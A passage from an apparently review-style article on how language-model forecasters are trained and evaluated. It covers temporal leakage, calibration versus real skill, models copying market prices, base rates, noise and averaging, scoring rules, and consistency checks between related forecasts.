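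Better calibration, by contrast, did transfer beyond forecasting. OpenForecaster's stated confidence became more reliable on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, and on two exam-style benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. The model had no articles to read in these tests.

The researchers also tested whether the model's forecasts of events up to 2028 were consistent with one another. One measure was how much a bettor could profit from contradictions between them. The paper's main text reports a 44% improvement on this measure, but its detailed results give only 15%. Violations involving "A and B" fell by 75%, while contradictions between a statement and its negation rose by 46%. The model probably hadn't learned to reason better about probability, because it became worse at making the chances of Yes and No add up to 100%.

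### Training the search as well

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes work by Mantic, a forecasting company. The most successful tournament systems had until then combined an off-the-shelf model with information gathered for the question, and Mantic wanted to know whether a model trained for forecasting would do better. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jeen and co-authors trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions, and that it then marginally outperformed Google's Gemini 3 Pro on a Metaculus score. Training added seven points when the model had research to read, but only three when it did not.

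In that project, as in Turtel and colleagues' work, the researchers collected the information before training. Afifi and colleagues instead let the model search during training, so that the reward could also improve its choice of searches. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 Polymarket questions, all with forecast dates after the model's release, and filtered later information out of the search results. Calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.185 to 0.128. The share of questions on which the model submitted a forecast rose from 79% to nearly 100%.

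Afifi and colleagues say the trained model outperformed every leading model they tested. Its Brier score was 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. With only 265 questions, that difference is too small to show which model is better, and a constant forecast of 50% would have beaten both. The questions were hard because the researchers had excluded any with a market price below 10% or above 90%, but the market still scored 0.189.

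One of their examples also shows how outcome rewards can reinforce poor reasoning. In a forecast dated June 2026, a trained version of the model estimated the probability that Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter blocked the pages the model tried to open, and it found little beyond material from before the 2024 election. In its notes, it even treated Trump's return to office as uncertain. It answered 20%, the question resolved No, and the forecast scored well, with a Brier score of 0.04. In training, a reward for that outcome would have made the whole answer more likely, including the outdated reasoning.

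### Leakage through the order of training

Paleka and colleagues describe a problem that affects all training on past events. Suppose a model trains on a question about who will win an election, then on one about who will win the primaries that came before it. The model learns who the candidates were from the first question, so it can answer the second from memory. Rewarding that answer strengthens recall instead of forecasting.

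If the questions are sorted by date, the model's knowledge advances with them. By the time it reaches an event in June, it has learned about events in May. It therefore only practises forecasting over short periods, whereas users may want forecasts a year ahead.

Sorting questions by date can't remove all the leakage, because the questions overlap. Suppose one question runs from January to June and another from 1 to 15 March. If the model trains on the longer question first, it may learn something about June before making its March forecast. If it trains on the shorter one first, it has already been trained on the March outcome when it makes its January forecast.

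Researchers disagree about how much the order and repetition of training questions matter. Turtel and colleagues trained on each question only once, in date order, because repeating questions led to severe overfitting as the model "learns the future". Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between sorted and shuffled questions, and their final model went through the data five times. The type of question may explain the difference. In reward training, the model never sees the correct answer and can learn it only by guessing it, which is easy when the options are Yes and No but much harder when the answer is the name of a prime minister.

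The same problem can affect the test. In their reinforcement learning experiment, Turtel and colleagues required every test forecast to be dated after the last training outcome. Afifi and colleagues required only that the test questions resolve after all the training questions. Their test forecasts were dated 7 to 90 days before resolution, so the model could have learned in training about some events that happened after its forecast date.

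OpenForecaster had a smaller overlap. For a question that resolved on 10 May, the articles stopped on 10 April, but the model's training included events until the end of April. Questions that resolved from June onwards had no overlap, and the trained model still did better than the untrained one in every month of the test. This leakage therefore can't explain the whole improvement.

Live training avoids the problem more thoroughly, because a model that forecasts before the outcomes exist can't have them in its parameters, however far ahead it forecasts. *FutureWorld* (2026) presents a system that trains a model on a continuing stream of live questions. The model does its own searches and is rewarded based on the outcomes. An earlier live system, from the company UniPat AI, instead rewarded forecasts for meeting written criteria about the reasoning process. If training depends on outcomes,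 a model can learn from a one-year forecast only after a year. Paleka and colleagues would prefer a method that penalises memorisation directly, which none of the rewards described above does.

### Facts, calibration and inference

Even without leakage, a model's score can improve for several reasons. A model that gets better at forecasting interest rates after training may have learned a new fact, such as the appointment of a new central bank governor. It may have become better calibrated by learning that events it rates at 90% happen only 75% of the time. Or it may have become better at drawing inferences from evidence, such as what falling inflation implies for the bank's next decision.

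The calibration error can be used to estimate how much calibration could contribute. If the forecasts are sorted into bins by probability, each bin has a gap d, which is its average forecast minus the share of its events that happened. Subtracting d from every forecast in the bin lowers the bin's average Brier score by exactly d². Calibration error is the average absolute value of d across all forecasts, and the average of d² is at least the square of that. Recalibration would therefore have lowered the Brier score on those questions by at least the squared calibration error. The table applies this to the results of Turtel and colleagues.

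| Model and test | Calibration error before and after training | Brier score before and after training | Total gain | Gain available from recalibration alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, Polymarket | 0.089, 0.062 | 0.215, 0.190 | 0.025 | at least 0.008 |
| Qwen3-32B, Metaculus | 0.218, 0.104 | 0.247, 0.179 | 0.068 | at least 0.047 |
| Qwen3-32B, generated questions | 0.173, 0.060 | 0.243, 0.198 | 0.045 | at least 0.030 |

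A simple correction to the untrained Qwen3-32B's forecasts could thus have achieved about two thirds of the improvement from training, without making the model better at distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. For the DeepSeek model, which was better calibrated to begin with, the figure is about a third. Both figures are somewhat too high, because the correction is fitted to the same outcomes it is tested on, and each bin of the Metaculus test had only about 30 questions. A fair comparison would fit the correction on the training questions and apply it to the test.

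A lower calibration error doesn't always mean better forecasts. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a papal election with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, because 20% of the favourites won rather than 10%, but has a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099) and is much more useful.

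Measures that don't depend on the exact probabilities a model states can show whether it has improved at more than calibration. One is the AUC, which stays the same if a correction changes the model's probabilities but not the order of its forecasts. Turtel and colleagues report Brier scores and calibration but not the AUC. For written answers, accuracy can be used instead, because changing the stated probability doesn't change whether the answer is correct. OpenForecaster's accuracy rose, so it must have learned more than calibration.

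Separating learned facts from better inference is harder. The copies trained on random preferences rule out the effect of merely reading the news, but not the effect of learning the outcomes. Testing at increasing distances from the training period helps because facts go out of date, but most facts would stay current over OpenForecaster's four test months. Jeen and co-authors' comparison of forecasts with and without research is more informative. The three-point gain without research could come from learned facts or better calibration. The larger gain with research suggests that the model also learned to use evidence better, although it may only have learned how much confidence to place in that evidence.

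Individual answers can be just as ambiguous. One of Chandak and colleagues' questions asked who would give Harvard a week to produce records about its exchange visitor programme. Before training, the model answered Kristi Noem, the Homeland Security secretary, with 95% confidence, because the articles described a similar demand from her. Late in training, it picked up on a mention of the Secretary of State in the question's background and correctly answered Marco Rubio. The correct answer reflected closer reading of the question, but it also depended on information about who held the office. Rubio became Secretary of State in January 2025, within the period of the training questions, so the model may have learned this from them.

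OpenForecaster still made some errors of inference after training. Asked when New York City would certify the results of its primary of 24 June 2025, it reasoned that certification usually takes two to six weeks, which gives a date between 8 July and 5 August. It then contradicted this reasoning by answering 15 August, with a probability of 20%. The correct answer was 15 July, and the low probability limited the penalty for the error.

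## Sources of accuracy other than a model's own judgement

A forecaster can score well without understanding much about the events. It can repeat the market price, answer No to most questions, average out its random errors, or make a lucky guess about one thing that determines the answers to many questions. Several of these methods also work in live tests, where the forecaster cannot recall the outcome.

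### Market prices in the prompt

On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, the prompt for each market question can include the market's forecast from ten days before the deadline. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that several models copied this forecast. GPT-4.5 was then the best model on market questions, ahead of newer models. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

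A pseudonymous author, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. The data are public, so others can repeat the calculations. The results use the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

100 × (1 − √Brier score).

ForecastBench runs its own models on the same questions with and without the market price. It scores them on an index where higher is better and answering 50% every time gives 50. The models' median index was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but repeating the price unchanged would have scored higher, at 70.93. The equivalent Brier scores, where lower is better, are about 0.235, 0.102 and 0.085. The models had no search tool, so 51.5 probably understates what they could do with current news.

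The size of this benefit is uncertain. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) compares matched runs from July 2024 and finds a typical improvement of only 0.033 in the Brier score. The two analyses cover different rounds and models, which may explain why their estimates differ. In both, the market price nearly always helped.

Dominus also tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Without a correction, about 13 entries would seem to beat the market by luck even if all 527 were exactly as accurate as the market.

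This test uses ForecastBench's adjusted scores, which compare each forecast with the price on the day of the deadline, although Dominus describes it as a comparison with the price the entrants saw. The deadline price is ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084. An entrant could therefore fail the test by copying the price in its prompt. Dominus's count of leaderboard entries is fairer because it uses the older price, and 204 of the 273 entries scored no better than they would have by repeating that price.

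Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the market, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the newer price. Dominus reports their p-values (0.004 and 0.017) without the correction, because others had already singled them out. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark's human comparison. But the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out Cassi's system for its high score on market questions, many of which are also in Dominus's data, so the system's p-value still needs some correction for that selection.

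### Resemblance and copying

A forecast can be close to the market price without being copied from it. About half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where most sensible forecasters would agree with the market. A system might also read the same news as the traders and reach the same conclusion. GPT-4.5's exact matches with market prices are stronger evidence of copying than its correlation with them, but we can't tell from the matches how it produced each answer.

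The superforecasters also saw market prices. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." If a model's accuracy is discounted because it had access to market prices, the superforecasters' accuracy should be too.

Good Judgment offers more direct evidence from the Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions. The AI system explained one forecast by writing that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment contrasts this with how superforecasters responded to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. Markets swung towards expecting no more rate rises, but superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right. The example illustrates independent judgement well, but the company chose it after the outcome was known.

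Removing the price from the prompt doesn't guarantee independence either because, as Paleka and colleagues point out, human forecasts can also reach a model through its training data or search results. Manifold users had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model exposed to their bets and comments could repeat the crowd's view even with no price in its prompt.

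### Information that the market lacks

A model can be less accurate than the market and still know something that the traders have missed. To look for such knowledge, Vaticinus Research fitted a statistical formula that predicts outcomes from the market price alone, then added the model's forecast as a second input. The gain per forecast is

ΔLL = (log-likelihood with price and forecast − log-likelihood with price alone) / N,

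where N is the number of forecasts and the log-likelihood measures how well the formula fits the outcomes. A model that copies the price has a gain of about zero. So does one that independently reaches the market's conclusions, which means that ΔLL measures new information and not independence.

Even a useless extra input improves the fit slightly, by about 1/(2N) on average. After subtracting this amount, Vaticinus Research found an average gain of 0.0012 for ForecastBench's models over 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026. That is like raising the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1%. For 23 superforecasters in the one round with human forecasts, the average gain was 0.091, or about 10%.

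The comparison with people is probably unfair to the models. The conference slides for ForecastBench (2025) show that people had up to ten days to forecast after the organisers recorded the market price. Vaticinus Research seems to have used this early price, which scored 0.131 (lower is better) on 56 of the superforecasters' questions. By Dominus's figures, the price on the day of the deadline scored 0.100 on nearly the same set. So a superforecaster who looked up the newer price would have appeared to add a lot of information. Access to the newer price can't explain the whole human advantage, because the superforecasters' median scored 0.083.

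Newer models did not add more information to the market price than older ones. Vaticinus Research, which also develops forecasting systems, concludes that two years of larger and better models made no difference. Yet Bastani and colleagues found that models without access to prices were improving by 0.036 Brier points a year. Both results can be right if newer models' forecasts reflect more of the information already in market prices but little other information. That would be progress in forecasting, though it would add little for someone who can look up the price.

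### Base rates

Most forecasting questions ask whether something will change by a deadline, and most of those changes don't happen. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) tested Google's PaLM 2 on questions from a prediction market for Google employees. They chose questions that were open on 1 August 2022, just after the model's training data ended, and tried prompts based on superforecasters' methods. PaLM 2 tended to give most events low probabilities, which improved its score because most of the questions resolved No.

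Suppose 20% of a set of questions resolve Yes. Answering 20% every time gives a Brier score of 0.16, much better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Pratt and colleagues therefore also used a weighted score, which averages the Brier scores for Yes and No outcomes with equal weight. On this measure, answering 20% every time scores

(0.64 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.34,

while answering 50% still scores 0.25. The weighted score removes the reward for guessing No, but it also penalises honesty. A forecaster who correctly judges that every event has a 20% chance would do better by saying 50%. It is safer to keep the ordinary Brier score and compare the model with a forecaster who always gives the base rate.

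Some dataset questions are especially easy to answer from base rates. Paleka and colleagues note that half of ForecastBench's early question bank came from a database of armed conflict and protest. One template asked whether a country would have more than ten times its usual number of events of a given type, such as riots, in a 30-day period. A forecaster could answer close to 0% every time and do well without knowing anything about the country.

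More recent models don't all lean towards No, and the better ones beat the base rate. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 resolved questions, 27% of which had resolved Yes, and tested it on 965 others. Always answering with the test questions' base rate of 28.5% would have scored 0.204. The model scored 0.186 before training and 0.165 after the most successful version of the training.

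Training lowered many of the model's forecasts, which helps when most questions resolve No. The model's calibration error before training was 0.110, so correcting its probabilities would have improved the Brier score by at least 0.012 (0.110 squared), more than half of the total gain of 0.021. The AUC also rose from 0.725 to 0.751, so the model seems to have become slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

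### Differences by subject and wording

An average score can hide large differences between subjects. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on 150 prediction-market questions, 25 on each of six subjects. The table gives the average accuracy of the four models.

| Subject | Accuracy without news | Accuracy with news |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
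| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |

All four models answered the same 25 questions per subject, so the average for each subject is much less certain than it would be with 100 independent observations. For a single model, each question changes the accuracy by four percentage points, and the standard error is seven to ten points. The gap between geopolitics and finance is too large to dismiss as luck, but many of the smaller differences could be luck. High accuracy on geopolitics also doesn't necessarily reflect knowledge of the subject. If most of the questions were about dramatic changes, a model could get most of them right by answering No.

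The paper also reports Brier scores, but some of them can't be right. In geopolitics without news, GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 88% and a Brier score of 0.40. If a model's probability agrees with its answer, a right answer scores at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1. The worst possible average would then be

0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34.

The likely cause is the prompt, which asked for Yes or No and a "confidence" without specifying what the confidence referred to. In one of the paper's examples, a model answers No with a confidence of 0.34, apparently meaning a 34% chance of Yes. In another, a model answers No with 0.85, apparently meaning an 85% chance of No. Reading the second figure as an 85% chance of Yes would make a good forecast look very inaccurate.

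Ambiguous questions can have a similar effect. One question asked whether "MATS applications" would open in March. Without news, a model took MATS to be an academic programme and correctly answered Yes. It answered No when given search results that were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which shows only that it misunderstood the question. On another question, about whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, headlines about a likely increase changed a correct No to a wrong Yes. That error reflects poor judgement about how often such threats become policy.

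### Bias, information and noise

People and models can also become more accurate by making fewer random errors. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates this from other kinds of improvement. The paper illustrates its model with a forecaster estimating the chance that two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads, which has a base rate of 25%. The table adds the average Brier score of four such forecasters.

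| Forecaster | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | 25% | 0.1875 |
| Wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time | 36% | 0.1996 |
| Sees the first toss | 0% after tails, 50% after heads | 0.125 |
| Sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first | 0% after tails, 50% after heads | 0.25 |

The forecaster who is wrong about the coin has bias, a consistent error in one direction. The forecaster who sees the first toss has information. The forecaster who sees an unrelated toss has noise, because their forecasts vary independently of the outcome.

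For real events, Satopää and colleagues imagine adding up all the evidence for and against an event into a number Z*, which has a variance of 1. The event happens if Z* is above zero. A forecaster's reading of the evidence is another number, Z, and the three components are

- bias = E[Z] − E[Z*],
- information = Cov(Z, Z*),
- noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*).

E is the average, Var is the variance and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two variables vary together. These values cannot be observed directly, so the researchers estimate them from many forecasts and outcomes, assuming that Z and Z* are normally distributed.

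In forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, untrained individuals had an average Brier score of 0.19 on 140 questions, 30 days before the outcome, and superforecasters had 0.08. In a statistical model of this difference, lower noise reduced the individuals' score by an estimated 23.5%, lower bias by 15.0% and more information by 8.1%. Noise reduction therefore accounted for about half of the improvement that the model could explain.

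Superforecasters were more consistent, but they also had more information, estimated at 0.60 against 0.32 for the untrained individuals, where 1 would be perfect knowledge of the outcome. They worked in teams, and the organisers had selected them for their good scores, which very noisy forecasters would rarely achieve. The noise estimate may also include systematic errors that the model doesn't describe well.

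### What averaging can and can't add

Averaging reduces noise without anyone learning more about the event. Suppose k forecasters each mistake a different unrelated toss for the first one. The average of their forecasts has an expected Brier score of

0.1875 + 0.0625 / k.

One such forecaster scores 0.25 and ten together score 0.194. Even a million together couldn't score better than 0.1875, the score of someone who has seen no tosses. One person who saw the real first toss would score 0.125.

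Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging improves human forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduce bias and make better use of information. The median forecast of a group of models, such as the twelve in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment, can therefore be more accurate than most of the individual forecasts even if no model has identified anything new. But models trained on similar text may share errors, which averaging does not remove.

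Turtel, Satopää and colleagues applied the same method to language models. They trained five copies of gpt-oss-120b on the same questions but rewarded each with a different scoring rule. All five rules give the best average score to honest forecasts, but the logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does, so training with it discourages them more strongly.

| Version | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC |
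|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Trained with the logarithmic score | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Trained with the Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |

The two trained versions in the table have almost identical Brier scores but, according to the analysis, for different reasons. The version trained with the logarithmic score had less noise, while the one trained with the Brier score had more information. This difference persisted when the researchers repeated both training runs with three random seeds. However, they tried only one model and one set of questions, and three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose software produced the questions.

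The result matters for interpreting a leaderboard because the Brier score gives no reason to choose one of the two models over the other. Averaging many answers can remove much of a model's noise, so someone who does this would prefer the model with more information, while someone who relies on a single answer might prefer the less noisy one.

### Rare events in an average score

Some accuracy comes from the way scores weigh different questions. In Paleka and colleagues' example of the papal election, one forecaster answers 1% for every cardinal, while another picks out five favourites and gives the eventual winner 10%. Their average Brier scores differ by only 0.0014, because 95 of the 100 questions are about cardinals whom both considered very unlikely.

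Rare events in general have little effect on an average Brier score. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who always gives the base rate scores

(0.25 + 0.0475) / 2 = 0.149.

Suppose one forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about events with even odds, and scores 0.125. Another knows nothing about the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others, and scores 0.099. The second forecaster has a much better (lower) average Brier score, although perfect foresight about rare disasters might be worth far more to a government.

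The two would be closer under the logarithmic score. If the second forecaster gives well-calibrated forecasts of about 82% and 18% on the even questions, their average logarithmic score improves by 0.108. Perfect foresight about the rare events improves the average score by 0.099.

However, the logarithmic score is very sensitive to mistakes in deciding what happened. If a question wrongly resolves Yes, a forecaster who sensibly gave the event 0.1% gets a huge penalty. Paleka and colleagues consider a set of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, with a share η of the outcomes recorded wrongly. Even someone who knows every true probability would then score better by never going below

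t = 2η / (1 + 2η)

or above 1 − t. An earlier study by Paleka and co-authors found error rates of 1% to 5% when an AI search tool decided the outcomes. In this example, the best lower limit would be about 2% at the lower error rate and 9% at the higher one. A cautious model could therefore outscore a better-informed one because of errors in the grading.

### One bet across many questions

Large question sets reduce the effect of luck only if the questions are reasonably independent. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about US policy in 2025, such as whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depended on who won the presidential election. An honest forecaster would work out each probability under both results and average them, but a gambler could assume that one candidate would win and answer every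 question accordingly.

They simplify this to a hidden coin toss that affects a whole set of questions. If the coin lands heads, each question has a two-thirds chance of resolving Yes, and if it lands tails, a one-third chance. The honest forecast for each question is 50%. Paleka and colleagues use the logarithmic score, but the Brier score gives the same ranking:

| Forecast on every question | Hidden coin lands heads | Hidden coin lands tails | Average |
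|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 33% | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |

The honest forecaster scores best on average but, with enough questions, almost never wins, because one of the two gamblers does better. If a benchmark includes many models with different leanings, the top score may also belong to one that was confidently right about a single event. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models gamble like this. A model could gain the same advantage without doing so deliberately if it was overconfident about an election and the candidate it favoured won.

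More questions of the same kind would hardly help. The correlation between any two outcomes in this example is 1/9, so n questions are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)/9)

independent ones for estimating a gambler's average score. A hundred questions are worth 8.3, and no number of questions is worth more than nine. A standard error that treats the hundred as independent would be about a third of its proper size.

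Testing forecasters in several periods with different starting dates keeps any one election from affecting all the results. Questions that resolve in different years aren't enough if the forecaster answers them all before the same election.

### Comparisons that isolate a model's contribution

Each of these other sources of accuracy requires its own control:

| Possible source of accuracy | Suitable comparison |
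|---|---|
| Market prices | The same model with and without prices, with market websites blocked from its searches |
| Base rates | A forecaster who gives each type of question its past frequency |
| Better calibration | The original model's forecasts after a correction fitted to earlier questions |
| News and search | Different models reading the same saved articles |
| Averaging | The same number of answers from each model |
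| Luck on linked questions | Several test periods that start on different dates |

Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every forecaster the market price and measuring how far each one improves on it. This is a good test of whether a system is useful to someone who already has the price. But Vaticinus Research points out that measuring improvement doesn't change the ranking when everyone answers the same questions, because it subtracts the same market score from every forecaster's result. It does show whether a forecaster did better than copying the price, which would score zero.

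The version without prices is more informative about a model's own judgement, because independently reaching the market's forecast is difficult and a model would get no credit for it in Paleka and colleagues' test. The new superforecaster round that the Forecasting Research Institute planned for autumn 2026 could allow both comparisons if people and models answered the same questions on the same day, once before seeing the current price and once after.

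## Whether accurate forecasts show understanding

Even if a system forecasts well without copying market prices or relying on base rates, its accuracy is evidence that it understands the events only if a system without understanding would probably do worse. Researchers have therefore tested abilities that usually accompany understanding but tournaments don't measure, such as giving consistent answers to related questions and predicting the effects of an intervention.

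### Prediction and explanation

A falling barometer predicts bad weather. Someone who knows only this pattern can forecast storms well, but might also expect to cause one by forcing the needle down. Knowing that the barometer measures air pressure would prevent that mistake, but it might not change their forecasts on ordinary days.

Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, distinguishes statistical modelling for causal explanation from modelling for prediction. She writes that many disciplines assume a model with high explanatory power must also predict well. The argument for forecasting tests relies on the reverse assumption, that good predictions come from a grasp of causes, but this is no safer. According to the textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), which summarises Shmueli's distinction, any method that produces predictions can serve as a predictive model.

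### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and his law also applied to problems beyond orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network trained only to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

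Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and turned the planets' coordinates into tokens. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next token. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen explained over 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

Next, they fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

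F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already represented masses and distances should have needed only a few examples. Vafa and colleagues gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

They also fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. For one sample of systems, the formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Five samples produced five different formulas, all nonsensical. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

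In a second experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained several such networks on the moves of the board game Othello, then fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructions were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. This suggests that the networks had learned only about as much of the board as they needed to predict legal moves. A language model might similarly learn only enough about a central bank to predict its usual decisions.

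In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the orbit failure to details of the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. The network therefore had to learn which bins were close together in space, and Liu and colleagues found that it had only partly done so. Without accurate positions, it couldn't calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

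Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the training data, so that small errors didn't build up. Their network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. To get it to represent forces, they also had to limit how far back it could look. The last two positions are enough to predict the next one, because over a short time Δt

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

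where r is now the planet's position and a is its acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A network that sees only recent positions can't fit a whole ellipse, so it has to work out the bend.

Training on prediction can therefore produce a representation of the force law, and the original failure isn't a general limit of such training. But a network can also predict orbits by fitting ellipses, so its accuracy alone doesn't show which method it uses. Researchers could identify the method here because they knew which law to look for. Nobody knows an equivalent law for elections or wars, so tests of forecasters have to use other checks, such as whether the forecasts obey the laws of probability.

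### Consistency between related forecasts

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who assigns 0.6 to one event and 0.5 to the only alternative. By its own probabilities, the forecaster should be willing to pay 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the first event happens, and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if the alternative happens. A bettor who sells it both contracts receives $1.10, pays out $1 on one of them, and keeps 10 cents whichever event happens. If the probabilities had added up to 0.9, the bettor could have made the same profit by buying both contracts.

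Such errors are visible immediately, without waiting for the outcome. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten checks of this kind, including these:

| Check | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | A 60% chance of a strike leaves 40% for no strike |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | Winning by five points can't be likelier than winning by one |
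| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 50% for A and 40% for B given A make 20% for both |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) P(B) + P(A given not B) P(not B) | 80% × 25% + 20% × 75% = 35% |

They measured each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee against a forecaster who offered its probabilities as market prices. For a forecast a of an event and b of its opposite, this is

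−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 1. Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5 add up to 1.1 and get an inconsistency score of about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues used as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 are also off by 0.1, but they score about 0.057, because an error of ten percentage points raises the score more near 0% or 100%.

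OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the negation checks based on questions from forecasting sites and 27% of the consequence checks. The model received each question separately.

Among the forecasting systems tested, the more consistent ones also tended to be more accurate. Violations of the conditional check had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions generated from news. Error rates on the MMLU exam had weaker correlations with the same Brier scores, 0.55 and 0.38, so the link may not just reflect better models being better at everything. The negation check was much less informative, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. With ten checks and a small selection of models, some high correlations could be due to chance, though the conditional check had high correlations on both sets of questions.

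Forecasts can also be consistent without reflecting any knowledge of the events. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives the example of a system that, for questions with three possible answers, always gives 1/3 to any single answer and 2/3 to its opposite. Such a system passes every consistency check. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions, so that probabilities of 0.6 for an event and 0.5 for its opposite would become about 0.55 and 0.45. This improved the model's results on the checks used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve its results on other checks or its accuracy.

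### Whether fixing contradictions improves accuracy

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success by using the reasoning behind the forecasts. For each question from ForecastBench, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions, such as its opposite. GPT-5.1 researched and answered all the questions separately. A smaller model, fine-tuned on earlier questions, then read each group of answers and the reasoning behind them, and revised the probabilities.

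| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sums to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model reading the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Averaging ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Moving the forecasts to a consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the fine-tuning | +4.0% | −100% |

The best method lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%, so the reasoning evidently contained information that the probabilities didn't. But averaging achieved about 70% of the full gain without considering logic, which suggests that much of the benefit may come from reducing random errors. The test was also a backtest with date-filtered searches, and researching several versions of each question gives later information more chances to leak in. A model that reads all the reasoning could then use that information.

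When Filbry and colleagues asked related questions in separate chats, three models broke the laws of probability in over half of the scenarios for nearly every type of check. In a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. These models can evidently apply the rules when they see their earlier answers. Across chats, however, they don't seem to draw on one settled set of beliefs about the event, which could explain the contradictions. Alternatively, their answers may vary at random between chats, which would produce contradictions even if the average answers were consistent.

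### Conditional and causal questions

A conditional question is about how likely one event is if another happens, while a causal question is about what difference the other event would make. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Scott Alexander, 2026) illustrates the difference with an election. The Democrats might win because the economy is already bad under a Republican president, and it might then stay bad. In that case, a Democratic victory would predict a bad economy without causing it.

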